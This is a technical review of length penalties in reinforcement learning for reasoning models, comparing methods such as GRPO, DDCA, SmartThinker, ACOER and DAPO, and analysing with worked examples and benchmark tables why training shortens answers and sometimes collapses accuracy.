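A_len = p × (σ(z) − mean of σ(z) over the other correct answers)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer exceeds the average correct length, and σ is the sigmoid. The length terms of the correct answers sum to zero, so correct answers keep their full credit on average. The factor p relaxes the penalty on hard problems.

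Across four test sets, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 19% fewer tokens with DDCA than with plain RLOO (4,908 against 6,061), and average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.5%. With a second model, DeepScaleR, DDCA cut tokens by 32% from the starting point, but AIME accuracy fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

DDCA can still give a correct answer a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, six of them equally long and one longer. With β at 0.5, the highest value the paper tested, the longer answer gets 0.14 for correctness and loses 0.23 for length, which leaves −0.09. The factor p reduces the length penalty most at low pass rates, where a correct answer's advantage would have stayed positive anyway, and barely reduces it at high pass rates, where the advantage is most likely to turn negative.

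Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, put a cap on the penalty instead. They first estimate the length at which an answer is most likely to be right. If the lengths of all answers have mean m and standard deviation s, those of the correct answers have mean M and standard deviation S, and both follow bell curves, that length is

ℓ* = (s²M − S²m)/(s² − S²)

provided S is smaller than s. If the correct answers vary more, the target is the shortest answer in the group. The bell curve is a rough assumption: in a check on olympiad problems, the lengths passed one standard test for it on 63% of problems and a stricter one on only 20%.

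A correct answer pays a price k for each token beyond the target. Hu and colleagues set k separately for each group, at

k = share of wrong answers / (largest excess among correct answers − mean excess over the whole group)

where wrong answers count as having no excess. This is the highest price at which no correct answer falls below the mean. The longest correct answer lands exactly on the mean and gets an advantage of zero, unless it is within the target. When every answer is correct, k is zero and the group has no effect on the update.

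The table shows the results of applying the three methods to the group of six answers from the start of the section. DRPO uses λ = 0.1 and a maximum of 8,000 tokens, and DDCA uses β = 0.5. The scales differ, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

| Answer | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, α = 1 | DRPO weight | DDCA | SmartThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +1.58 | 1.85 | +0.68 | +1.52 |
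| Correct, 2,500 tokens | +1 | +1.15 | 0.99 | +0.63 | +1.14 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +1 | −0.18 | 0.15 | +0.49 | 0 |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −0.85 | separate term | −0.60 | −0.89 |

SmartThinker raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.0% to 40.8% while cutting its answers from 14,829 tokens to 9,277. The gain amounts to seven more correct attempts out of 120, with four attempts at each of 30 problems. SmartThinker also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over three test sets from 60.7% to 61.9% and cut the length of its answers by nearly half.

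When Hu and colleagues replaced the cap with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per token, the smaller model's average accuracy was only 57.5%. But at that rate, a correct answer more than 1,000 tokens over the target scored below a wrong one. A lower fixed penalty might have done much better.

The cap has a weakness on hard problems because the length penalty rises with the share of wrong answers. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, at 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, and the target is 6,000. The penalty is then 0.000143 per token, and the 12,000-token solution is not reinforced, even though the model rarely solves the problem.

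### Why wrong answers can grow longer

Other features of the training algorithms work in the opposite direction and lengthen failed answers. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyse PPO, which estimates an advantage for each token. The influence of the final reward fades by a factor d with each step back from the end of the answer, and d is usually 0.95. Let R be the difference between the final reward and the reward PPO expected. Over a long answer, the influence adds up to about R/(1 − d), or 20R. The software then averages over all T tokens, so the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is roughly

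−20R/T

If an answer fails and R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude from the formula that PPO favours longer answers after failure and shorter ones after success. Setting d to 1 removes the dependence on length, but errors in the expected reward then accumulate over the answer and can make training unstable.

They tested this on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. Loss fell as the answers got longer. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since dividing by a larger answer length T lowers the loss whatever made the answers longer.

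GRPO has no such fading, but its original version also divides by answer length. This weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this helps explain why wrong answers get longer during training. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

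Their replacement, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each algorithm and no length penalty. Answers grew under both while the reward was rising quickly, but after the improvement slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test sets were also much shorter.

Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation. Dividing by length needn't reduce a longer answer's total weight, because the answer also has more tokens to add up. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the answer less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. But a negative advantage also makes the answer's other tokens less likely, including those that prolonged it, so the effect on the ending token doesn't by itself determine whether answers get longer. Their own proof that GRPO tends to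 favour the shorter of two correct answers also relies on the division by length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the view that failures drive the growth. A model that learned from both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct answers. How much the division matters in practice is less certain. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effect is small in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that scores whole answers instead of single tokens.

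*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones. The paper's calculation multiplies each answer's length by its advantage and adds up the results. In the six-answer group without a penalty, this gives 8,500 tokens for the correct answers minus 9,800 for the wrong ones, a net push towards shorter answers. The calculation weights every token equally, so it leaves out the bias introduced by dividing by length.

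Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,462 tokens for correct answers on AIME 2024 and 14,269 for wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports a large gap in the same direction for another small model trained with GRPO.

On problems the model sometimes solves, training can therefore shorten answers without any length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model with PPO on eight such problems. Its average answer length on AIME 2024 fell from 12,104 tokens to 6,752, and its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30.0%. A correct-only penalty adds to the pressure to shorten correct answers but doesn't discourage long incorrect ones, which receive zero reward at any length.

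## Charging failed attempts for their length, and how training collapses

A fixed penalty per token discourages long incorrect answers, but it also changes the update on problems the model fails every time. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, at 12,000, 10,000, 8,000 and 2,000 tokens. With correctness rewards alone, this group would not affect the update. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the rollouts score −0.60, −0.50, −0.40 and −0.10, and these differences come entirely from length.

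GRPO gives these four failures advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. In the earlier group of four with a single correct answer, that answer's advantage was +1.73. Training therefore reinforces the shortest failure almost as strongly as a single correct answer.

### Why a lower price doesn't help

Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in an all-wrong group. A failure of ℓ tokens earns −cℓ, so its advantage is

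−c(ℓ − m)/(c × s) = −(ℓ − m)/s

The price c cancels. The table compares GRPO with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Failed rollout | GRPO, any price | No division, c = 0.00005 | No division, c = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | −1.07 | −0.20 | −0.004 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.53 | −0.10 | −0.002 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens | +1.60 | +0.30 | +0.006 |

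Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is correct. They also include a small constant, omitted from the formula above, that software usually adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The size of the penalty starts to matter again once c × s is no larger than this constant. If the constant were 0.0001, the penalty in this example would have to fall to about 0.00000003 per token to halve the advantages.

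Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the pressure to shorten answers from fading as their lengths converge. If the four failures ran to 1,012, 1,010, 1,008 and 1,002 tokens, GRPO would give them the same advantages as before, even though a ten-token difference has no practical importance. Without the division, the shortest would get an advantage of only +0.0003 at a penalty of 0.00005 per token.

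All-wrong groups become more common as the model shortens its answers. In the worked example, a full attempt at the hard problem succeeds 30% of the time, so all 16 rollouts fail in only 0.3% of groups. Once the model is making half-attempts that succeed 3% of the time, all 16 fail in 61% of groups. Each of those groups trains the model to shorten its answers further, with no successful rollout to counteract the effect.

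A correct-only penalty breaks this loop, because every rollout in an all-wrong group scores zero. But GRPO still pushes just as hard towards the shortest answer in groups where every rollout is correct, which make up 61% of groups on a problem the model solves 97% of the time.

### Training without the division

The simplest remedy is to leave the division out. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model this way. The stated reason is that the division gives enormous weight to small differences in behaviour when every rollout in a group is equally correct. Composer 2 is also trained with a length penalty, so length would be one of those differences.

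According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation reduces bias but makes the updates noisier. With correctness rewards, removing them may make little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Without either division, it got 52.9% and 54.4% right in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO.

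The choice seems to matter much more with a length penalty. In Arora and Zanette's test, the division made both length and accuracy fall. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) avoided GRPO because other studies had seen abrupt collapses when they combined it with a length penalty. It instead used RLOO, with a reward that penalizes correct answers for length and repeated second thoughts. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained this way wrote answers 53% shorter and gained 5.8 points of accuracy on average, but that result alone doesn't show how much the choice of algorithm contributed.

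Another remedy is to discard groups in which rewards differ only because of length. Chang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model only on groups with both right and wrong answers. Under a fixed penalty per token, this would remove the reward for short failures in all-wrong groups, though not in mixed ones. Their results don't isolate the effect of discarding groups. DAPO made answers as short in 50 steps as GRPO did in 600, but the researchers attribute the speed to another feature of DAPO, a mild penalty on overlong answers.

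### A comparison over 1,200 steps

Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward designs to find which ones make training collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, with standard GRPO on about 15,000 math problems, using 16 rollouts per problem and 1,200 steps. Only the reward differed between runs. They considered a run collapsed if its average reasoning length fell below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500) and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

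The run with a fixed per-token penalty used the reward c − 0.3ℓ/L. Training allowed L = 8,192 tokens of reasoning, so the penalty was about 0.000037 per token, roughly one and a half times the break-even penalty in the worked example. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for this run, a correct-only run and a run with no length penalty.

| Test set | Before training | Fixed price, step 400 | Fixed price, step 1,200 | Correct-only, step 1,200 | No penalty, step 1,000 |
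|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 86.8% / 3,279 | 68.0% / 561 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 88.8% / 4,091 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 77.8% / 5,186 | 40.2% / 965 | 70.9% / 4,149 | 77.6% / 6,277 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 54.2% / 7,150 | 32.5% / 1,222 | 33.2% / 4,767 | 56.2% / 7,982 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 30.0% / 11,643 | 0.0% / 1,810 | 10.0% / 8,191 | 33.3% / 11,836 |

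After 400 steps with the fixed penalty on length, the model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and had lost two points of accuracy there and none on AIME. By step 1,200 it solved none of the 30 AIME problems, so short experiments can miss the collapse. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also reports unexpected behaviour late in training for Qwen3 models trained with a steeper version of this reward, c − ℓ/L.

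Lee and colleagues then varied the weight of the length penalty on wrong answers from 0 to 0.10, while giving correct answers the same brevity bonus, 0.3(1 − ℓ/L), in every run. They ran the zero-weight (correct-only) version with two random seeds. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the starting model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Step | Weight 0, first seed | Weight 0, second seed | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
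|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
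| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs that penalized wrong answers for their length collapsed, even the one with a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse. They think penalizing length only in correct answers avoids this main cause, but that training can still collapse by chance if the correct answers become too short.

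The first correct-only seed is their stable case, but it is stable only on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, its score fell from 30% to 10%, a loss of six problems. On OlympiadBench, it fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, and chance is a much less likely explanation there because the benchmark has 674 problems. The 33.2% is almost as low as the collapsed fixed-penalty run's score, even though the correct-only model still wrote nearly four times as many tokens.

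### Whether the penalty on failures caused the collapse

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to two effects of GRPO's normalization. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a length penalty on the wrong ones steadily favours shorter failures. In all-wrong groups, they argue, the standard deviation approaches zero as the lengths converge, so the advantages diverge and produce explosive updates.

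The advantages can't diverge, because no standardized score in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 3.87 for a group of 16. The paper's proof uses a group of two, where each reward's distance from the mean always equals the standard deviation. Both advantages therefore have a size of exactly 1 however close the lengths are, unless the lengths are identical, in which case the advantages are zero. The proof describes the problem shown above, that the advantages don't shrink as the lengths get closer, which is milder than divergence but persistent.

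In the run with a weight of 0.01, most of the penalty's effect would still have to come from groups where every answer is wrong. In a mixed group at a pass rate of 70%, an extra 1,000 tokens would change a wrong answer's advantage by less than 0.003. Lee and colleagues calculate that all 16 rollouts fail in 2.8% of groups at a pass rate of 20%, and almost never at 70%. The share would rise to 44% at a pass rate of 5%, but they don't report how many problems that hard were in the training set.

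A more serious difficulty is the formula itself. As printed, a wrong answer in the weight experiment earns

−β(1 − ℓ/L)

where β is the weight. A very short failure loses almost the whole of β, and one that uses the full allowance loses nothing. This rewards long failures, the reverse of what the theory assumes, and the proof in the appendix explicitly assumes a reward that falls with length. The appendix's list of formulas repeats the printed version, so a single slip in the main text can't account for it.

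If the code matched the formula, the penalty on failures worked against the collapse, and the bonus for short correct answers must have caused it. The timing fits this reading, because the run with the largest weight kept the longest answers until step 1,000 and was the last to lose accuracy. A larger penalty on long failures should have sped up the collapse or made no difference. The run with a weight of 0.01 also closely tracked the second correct-only seed, at 1,598 tokens against 1,634 by step 600. But each positive weight had only one run, and the two correct-only seeds differ from each other by more than any of these differences, so the order could be chance. If the code had the opposite sign, the experiment weakly supports the theory.

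Two of the published methods in the comparison collapsed, ReCut to 65.6% on MATH-500 and GRPO-LEAD to 55.8%. Lee and colleagues list ReCut's reward as 1/|Y| for a correct answer and −1/|Y| for a wrong one, where |Y| is the number of tokens. Under this formula too, a long wrong answer scores better than a short one. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, so its length penalty in effect applies only to correct answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes this flat −1.

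The fixed per-token penalty is therefore the only design in the appendix that penalizes longer failures more, and the study reports one run of it. That run ended at 561 tokens on MATH-500, only slightly below the 591 of the correct-only seed that collapsed.

The headline count is also hard to reconcile with the list. Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. That makes 14 methods, but the study has only 11 designs. The second correct-only seed would account for one of the extra three. The appendix gives formulas for only nine, and at most six of those, including GRPO-LEAD, could belong to the group of eight.

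Seven of the nine formulas reward brevity in correct answers with a fixed strength, and all seven collapsed in at least one run. The other two, a plain correctness reward and the paper's adaptive method, did not collapse. Since Qwen3-1.7B already solves most problems of this kind, many groups probably contained only correct answers, and in those groups the division makes the strength of the bonus irrelevant. The experiment can't separate the harm of penalizing failures from the harm of rewarding short successes, so it doesn't show that penalizing failures is safe.

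A penalty with a step, such as a target length, is probably safer because the pressure to shorten ends once every rollout is below the step. Lee and colleagues also argue that such a penalty avoids this problem entirely, because a small change in length usually leaves the reward unchanged. But if a step at 5,000 tokens also applied to failures, the four failures at the start of this section would get advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, again at any strength.

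All the designs gave each rollout an extra point for closing its reasoning and presenting a final answer in the required form. This also favoured short failures, because a quick wrong guess earned the point but a long attempt that ran out of tokens before finishing did not. The rule can't have been enough to cause collapse, since the run with no length penalty had it too and stayed accurate, but it may have added to the effect of the other rewards.

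Training can also collapse without a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about audio with plain GRPO, and the model's responses shrank almost to nothing. The model apparently learned to answer without reasoning because that earned as much reward. Lee and colleagues' results come from one small model on math problems, so other models and tasks may need a different explanation.

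### Lowering the price when accuracy falls

Several methods try to prevent collapse by watching accuracy during training. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, kept the fixed price's formula, c − λℓ, but let the price λ change after every step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (accuracy − reference accuracy))

The reference is the model's accuracy before any shortening, estimated at 62%, and η sets how quickly the length penalty responds. The penalty rises when accuracy is above the reference and falls when accuracy is below it, stopping at zero.

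They trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an initial penalty of 0.001 per token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. Accuracy still held up at first, probably because the model's correct answers were about half as long as its wrong ones. A correct answer of 2,500 tokens would earn −1.5 and a wrong one of 5,000 would earn −5, so training the model to prefer short answers also trained it to prefer correct ones at that stage.

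With a fixed length penalty, length and accuracy both dropped sharply after about 100 steps. With the adjustable penalty, λ had reached zero by then and stayed near it. With it, the average training answer shortened from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, while test accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. At equal lengths, the adjustable penalty gave higher accuracy than the fixed one on nearly every test set, so its benefit went beyond stopping at the right moment.

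The result depends on η. If accuracy is ten points below the reference, the length penalty falls from its starting value to zero in 10 steps with η at 0.001 and in 100 steps with η at 0.0001. At 0.0001, the model collapsed before the penalty came down. At 0.01, a single bad batch could cut the penalty to zero, and the penalty then swung up and down, but the model survived because the penalty never stayed high for long. For this method, adjusting the penalty too fast seems safer than adjusting it too slowly.

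Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, applies the same idea to a correct-only bonus. A wrong answer earns nothing for its length, and a correct one earns

1 + α × log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B))/log 6

where B is a length budget and α is the strength. The budget is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The strength starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps.

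Lee and colleagues say the moving budget prevents over-compression, but it always sits below the current average length and falls with it, so each token saved raises the reward more as answers get shorter. The logarithm is also undefined for answers more than 2% longer than average, so the code must cap it in some way the formula doesn't show. The accuracy check seems to be the more useful safeguard, though the published tables don't show each part's effect separately.

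ACOER did much better than the fixed bonus. At step 1,200 the model got 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, compared with 88.8% and 5,553 before training. It matched the starting model's 55.3% on OlympiadBench with 46% fewer tokens, and solved two more AIME problems. The table breaks down the MATH-500 results by difficulty.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy with ACOER | Tokens before | Tokens with ACOER |
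|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2,814 | 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 3,266 | 845 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | 4,374 | 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 6,062 | 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% | 74.6% | 8,404 | 3,986 |

The model kept more of its reasoning on hard problems, as intended, yet accuracy fell at Level 5 and at no other level. The drop amounts to five of the 134 Level 5 problems in MATH-500. On MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 hard problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%, so the Level 5 loss may be mostly noise.

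It does show a weakness of any check on average accuracy. One extra problem solved at each of Levels 2, 3 and 4 offset most of the loss, so the overall score was only 0.4 points lower. A two-point threshold would not detect a drop that small, and neither would Su and Cardie's single reference. ACOER's check can also miss a slow decline, because it compares accuracy with its level 100 steps earlier instead of with a fixed standard. A model that lost 1.5 points every 100 steps would never trigger it.

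### Holding the penalty back

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, wait for accuracy to approach a target before they reward brevity at all. The target starts at 100% and moves towards the best validation accuracy so far. If r is the ratio of current accuracy to the target, the length reward is

1 − min(r¹²⁸, ℓ/L)

The large exponent makes this work almost like a switch. When r is 0.95, r¹²⁸ is about 0.001, so practically every answer gets the same length reward. When r is 0.99, only answers below about 28% of the maximum length get a higher reward for being shorter. When r reaches 1, every token affects the length reward.

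The method then multiplies the length reward by 0.000001 and adds it to a correctness reward of about 0.9. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a term this small makes no visible difference. But a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained this way used 271 tokens on MATH, compared with 557 after training on correctness alone, with almost the same accuracy (82.8% and 82.9%). The shortening almost certainly came from groups that were all right or all wrong, where GRPO's division magnifies even a millionth of a point. A weight ten times smaller did not shorten answers, which the small constant in the denominator would explain.

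The length reward applies to wrong answers too, so by Lee and colleagues' account these runs should have been prone to collapse. In one run on another model, with the weight ten times larger, accuracy and length did fall sharply near the end of training. They then recovered, presumably because the lower accuracy switched the length reward off. This is encouraging, but training lasted about 300 steps and limited answers to about 1,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about problems that need 10,000 tokens.

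In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) switch the length penalty on for some problems and off for others. They developed this method after seeing training collapse under a penalty that applied only to correct answers. They had trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and Arora and Zanette's reward at a penalty strength of 0.2, and accuracy began to decline after 40 steps. The table shows the model before training, at a checkpoint before the collapse, after the collapse, and with their own method, GRPO-λ.

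| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.4% / 2,370 | 93.4% / 5,577 | 74.1% / 15,326 |
| Correct-only penalty, before collapse | 95.4% / 1,323 | 94.2% / 2,874 | 71.9% / 9,266 |
| Correct-only penalty, after collapse | 94.6% / 250 | 86.0% / 507 | 32.1% / 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 95.5% / 1,114 | 96.0% / 2,990 | 74.4% / 8,714 |

The collapsed model lost less than a point on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but 42 points on AIME. A developer who tested only on GSM8K would have seen answers become nearly ten times shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

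This run is the best evidence that training can collapse without a length penalty on failed attempts, since wrong answers always earned zero. It also casts doubt on the idea that only all-wrong and all-correct groups trigger collapse. Dai and colleagues had selected problems that the model solved between two and six times out of eight. If those pass rates were accurate, at most about 1% of groups would have been all correct or all wrong at the start. The share of all-correct groups probably grew as the model improved, but training favored the shorter of two correct answers from the first step onward.

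GRPO-λ ranks the groups in each batch by pass rate and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. The rest are rewarded only for correctness, which protects the hard problems in a batch because a correct answer of any length earns the full reward. This kept accuracy stable for the 100 steps that Dai and colleagues report, at least two and a half times as long as before.

But the ranking is relative, so 20% of groups always get the penalty, even if accuracy is falling everywhere. Those groups are also the most likely to be all correct, and the division makes the push towards brevity strongest when every answer is correct. The method limits how much of each batch can do this damage but doesn't prevent it. Dai and colleagues note that penalising too large a share of groups makes accuracy hard to maintain, and that reasoning collapses quickly when the training data is too easy.

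Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe an earlier way to hold the penalty back. They compute a length score for each rollout from the shortest and longest in its group:

0.5 − (ℓ − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

This score is added to a correct answer's correctness reward. Before it is multiplied by a weight that the developer sets, the shortest answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. For a wrong answer, the score counts only if it is negative, so long failures lose reward but short ones don't gain any.

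This gives the four failures of 12,000, 10,000, 8,000 and 2,000 tokens scores of −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0, so the 2,000-token failure still scores highest. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so lowering the weight does weaken the pressure. But dividing by the range of lengths brings back the other problem, that the pressure doesn't fade as lengths converge. Four failures of 1,012, 1,010, 1,008 and 1,002 tokens would get the same scores as the first four.

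Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early in training, so it introduced what it calls a gradual warm-up, which applies no length penalty at first and a constant one for the rest of training. This gives a new model time to learn to solve problems before it has to be brief. The warm-up offers less protection against the collapses described here, because Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepScaleR were already capable reasoning models when the penalty began.

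## Length limits as a hidden penalty on long solutions

Training runs without a deliberate length penalty still limit the length of each rollout. A rollout that reaches the limit before giving an answer usually scores zero, even if a few hundred more tokens would have completed a sound solution. The limit therefore acts as a length penalty that is zero up to the last permitted token and equal to the whole reward after it.

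Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts with no length limit, but in only 5% with one. The chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail rises from 0.7⁸, or about 6%, to 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In about two thirds of groups, every rollout scores zero and the problem has no effect on the update, even though the model can solve it. A fixed penalty per token would be worse, because it would reward the shortest failure in such a group.

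Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one success. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. On average, nearly two of those seven would have reached the right answer with more tokens, but training discourages them as much as the attempts that went wrong.

### Scoring a rollout that runs out of room

Developers treat these cut-off rollouts in four main ways. The table shows the GRPO advantages for two groups of four rollouts. Group A has one right answer, one short wrong answer and two cut-off rollouts. Group B has one short wrong answer and three cut-off rollouts.

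| Treatment of cut-off rollouts | A: right answer | A: short wrong answer | A: each cut-off rollout | B: short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, like a wrong answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Reward of −1, below a wrong answer | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.73 |
| Gradual penalty near the limit | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | +1.73 |
| Left out of the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | none | 0 |

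The last row assumes that cut-off rollouts still count towards the group's mean.

A reward of −1 for over-limit responses is the riskiest choice for hard problems. If nearly every serious attempt runs over the limit, a wrong guess within the limit gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* uses −1 because about 10% of the model's outputs were abnormally long and repetitive. It also caps the advantage of a wrong answer at zero so that guessing isn't reinforced, but the long attempts in Group B would still have negative advantages.

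The gradual penalty comes from *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with no penalty up to 16,384 tokens. Over the next 4,096 tokens, the penalty grows steadily from 0 to 1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one of 20,480 tokens scores 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer scores. A rollout cut off at that limit scores −2. DAPO's own training discards groups without a right answer, so the +1.73 in Group B would not affect the model there.

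*DAPO* also tested leaving cut-off rollouts out of the update, which it calls overlong filtering. The researchers reasoned that punishing a sound but unfinished solution adds noise to the reward. Filtering made training more stable and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. After another change had brought the score to 38%, the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. Because the researchers added the changes one after another, these figures don't show what each would contribute alone. The model started near 0% and still had to learn to write long solutions, so punishing them would probably hurt it more than a model already trained to reason.

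### Why leaving out cut-off rollouts gives mixed results

Cursor found the later evidence mixed when it was developing its Composer 2 coding model. Its own small-scale tests showed no benefit from excluding cut-off rollouts, so it kept them in the update. Few of Composer 2's rollouts reach the limit anyway, because the model can summarize its work and continue from the summary.

Du, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2025) found in *UloRL* that filtering made answers grow too quickly. The gradual penalty did about as well as a zero reward, so they used the zero reward.

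*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) offers a likely explanation for the disagreement. It reports experiments on two versions of Qwen3-8B in which filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000. At the higher limit, the cut-off rollouts were mostly repetitive text or answers that never ended, which training ought to discourage. At the lower limit, more of them were reasoning that needed more tokens to finish.

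*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from NVIDIA, raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and concluded that developers should penalize overlong answers in the later stages but not the early ones.

The length limit can matter more than how training treats answers that exceed it. Du and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model that initially scored 70.9% on AIME 2025. It reached 73.5% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 79.9% with 64,000, and 82.8% with 128,000. Some of that gain probably came from the model being able to give longer answers on the test.

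A model that has shortened its answers to fit a limit can lengthen them again. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy under an 8,000-token limit, then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When NVIDIA raised the limit to 16,000, the average answer grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Extra tokens within a limit aren't penalized, so longer attempts don't have to overcome the per-token penalty that can keep a model making incomplete attempts.

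Some developers use the limit to shorten answers on purpose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, set a limit of 12,000 tokens without filtering in one stage of training.

### Tightening the limit in steps

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the token limit as its only length penalty, giving cut-off answers zero reward. The prompt also specifies how many tokens the model may use.

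Because a sudden tight limit can damage accuracy, they lowered it from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, with a round of GRPO training at each. After each round, they kept the version with the shortest answers, provided it had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on older AIME problems. The table compares this with training at a single limit, showing accuracy and average tokens on AIME 2024.

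| Model | Before training | 4,000 only | 2,000 only | 4,000, 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 29.4% / 15,484 | 29.0% / 8,301 | 27.0% / 7,574 | 27.1% / 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 40.3% / 9,463 | 37.2% / 6,366 | 33.3% / 5,528 | 36.5% / 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8% / 13,822 | 76.3% / 8,787 | 73.3% / 8,232 | 72.5% / 7,631 |

Tightening the length limit in steps left DeepScaleR's accuracy about three points higher than going straight to 2,000 tokens did. The gradual approach didn't help QwQ-32B, whose accuracy dropped sharply once its answers became shorter than a certain length. The DeepSeek model lost the least accuracy. It had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's answers, whereas the other two had already been through reinforcement learning and had less to gain from more of it.

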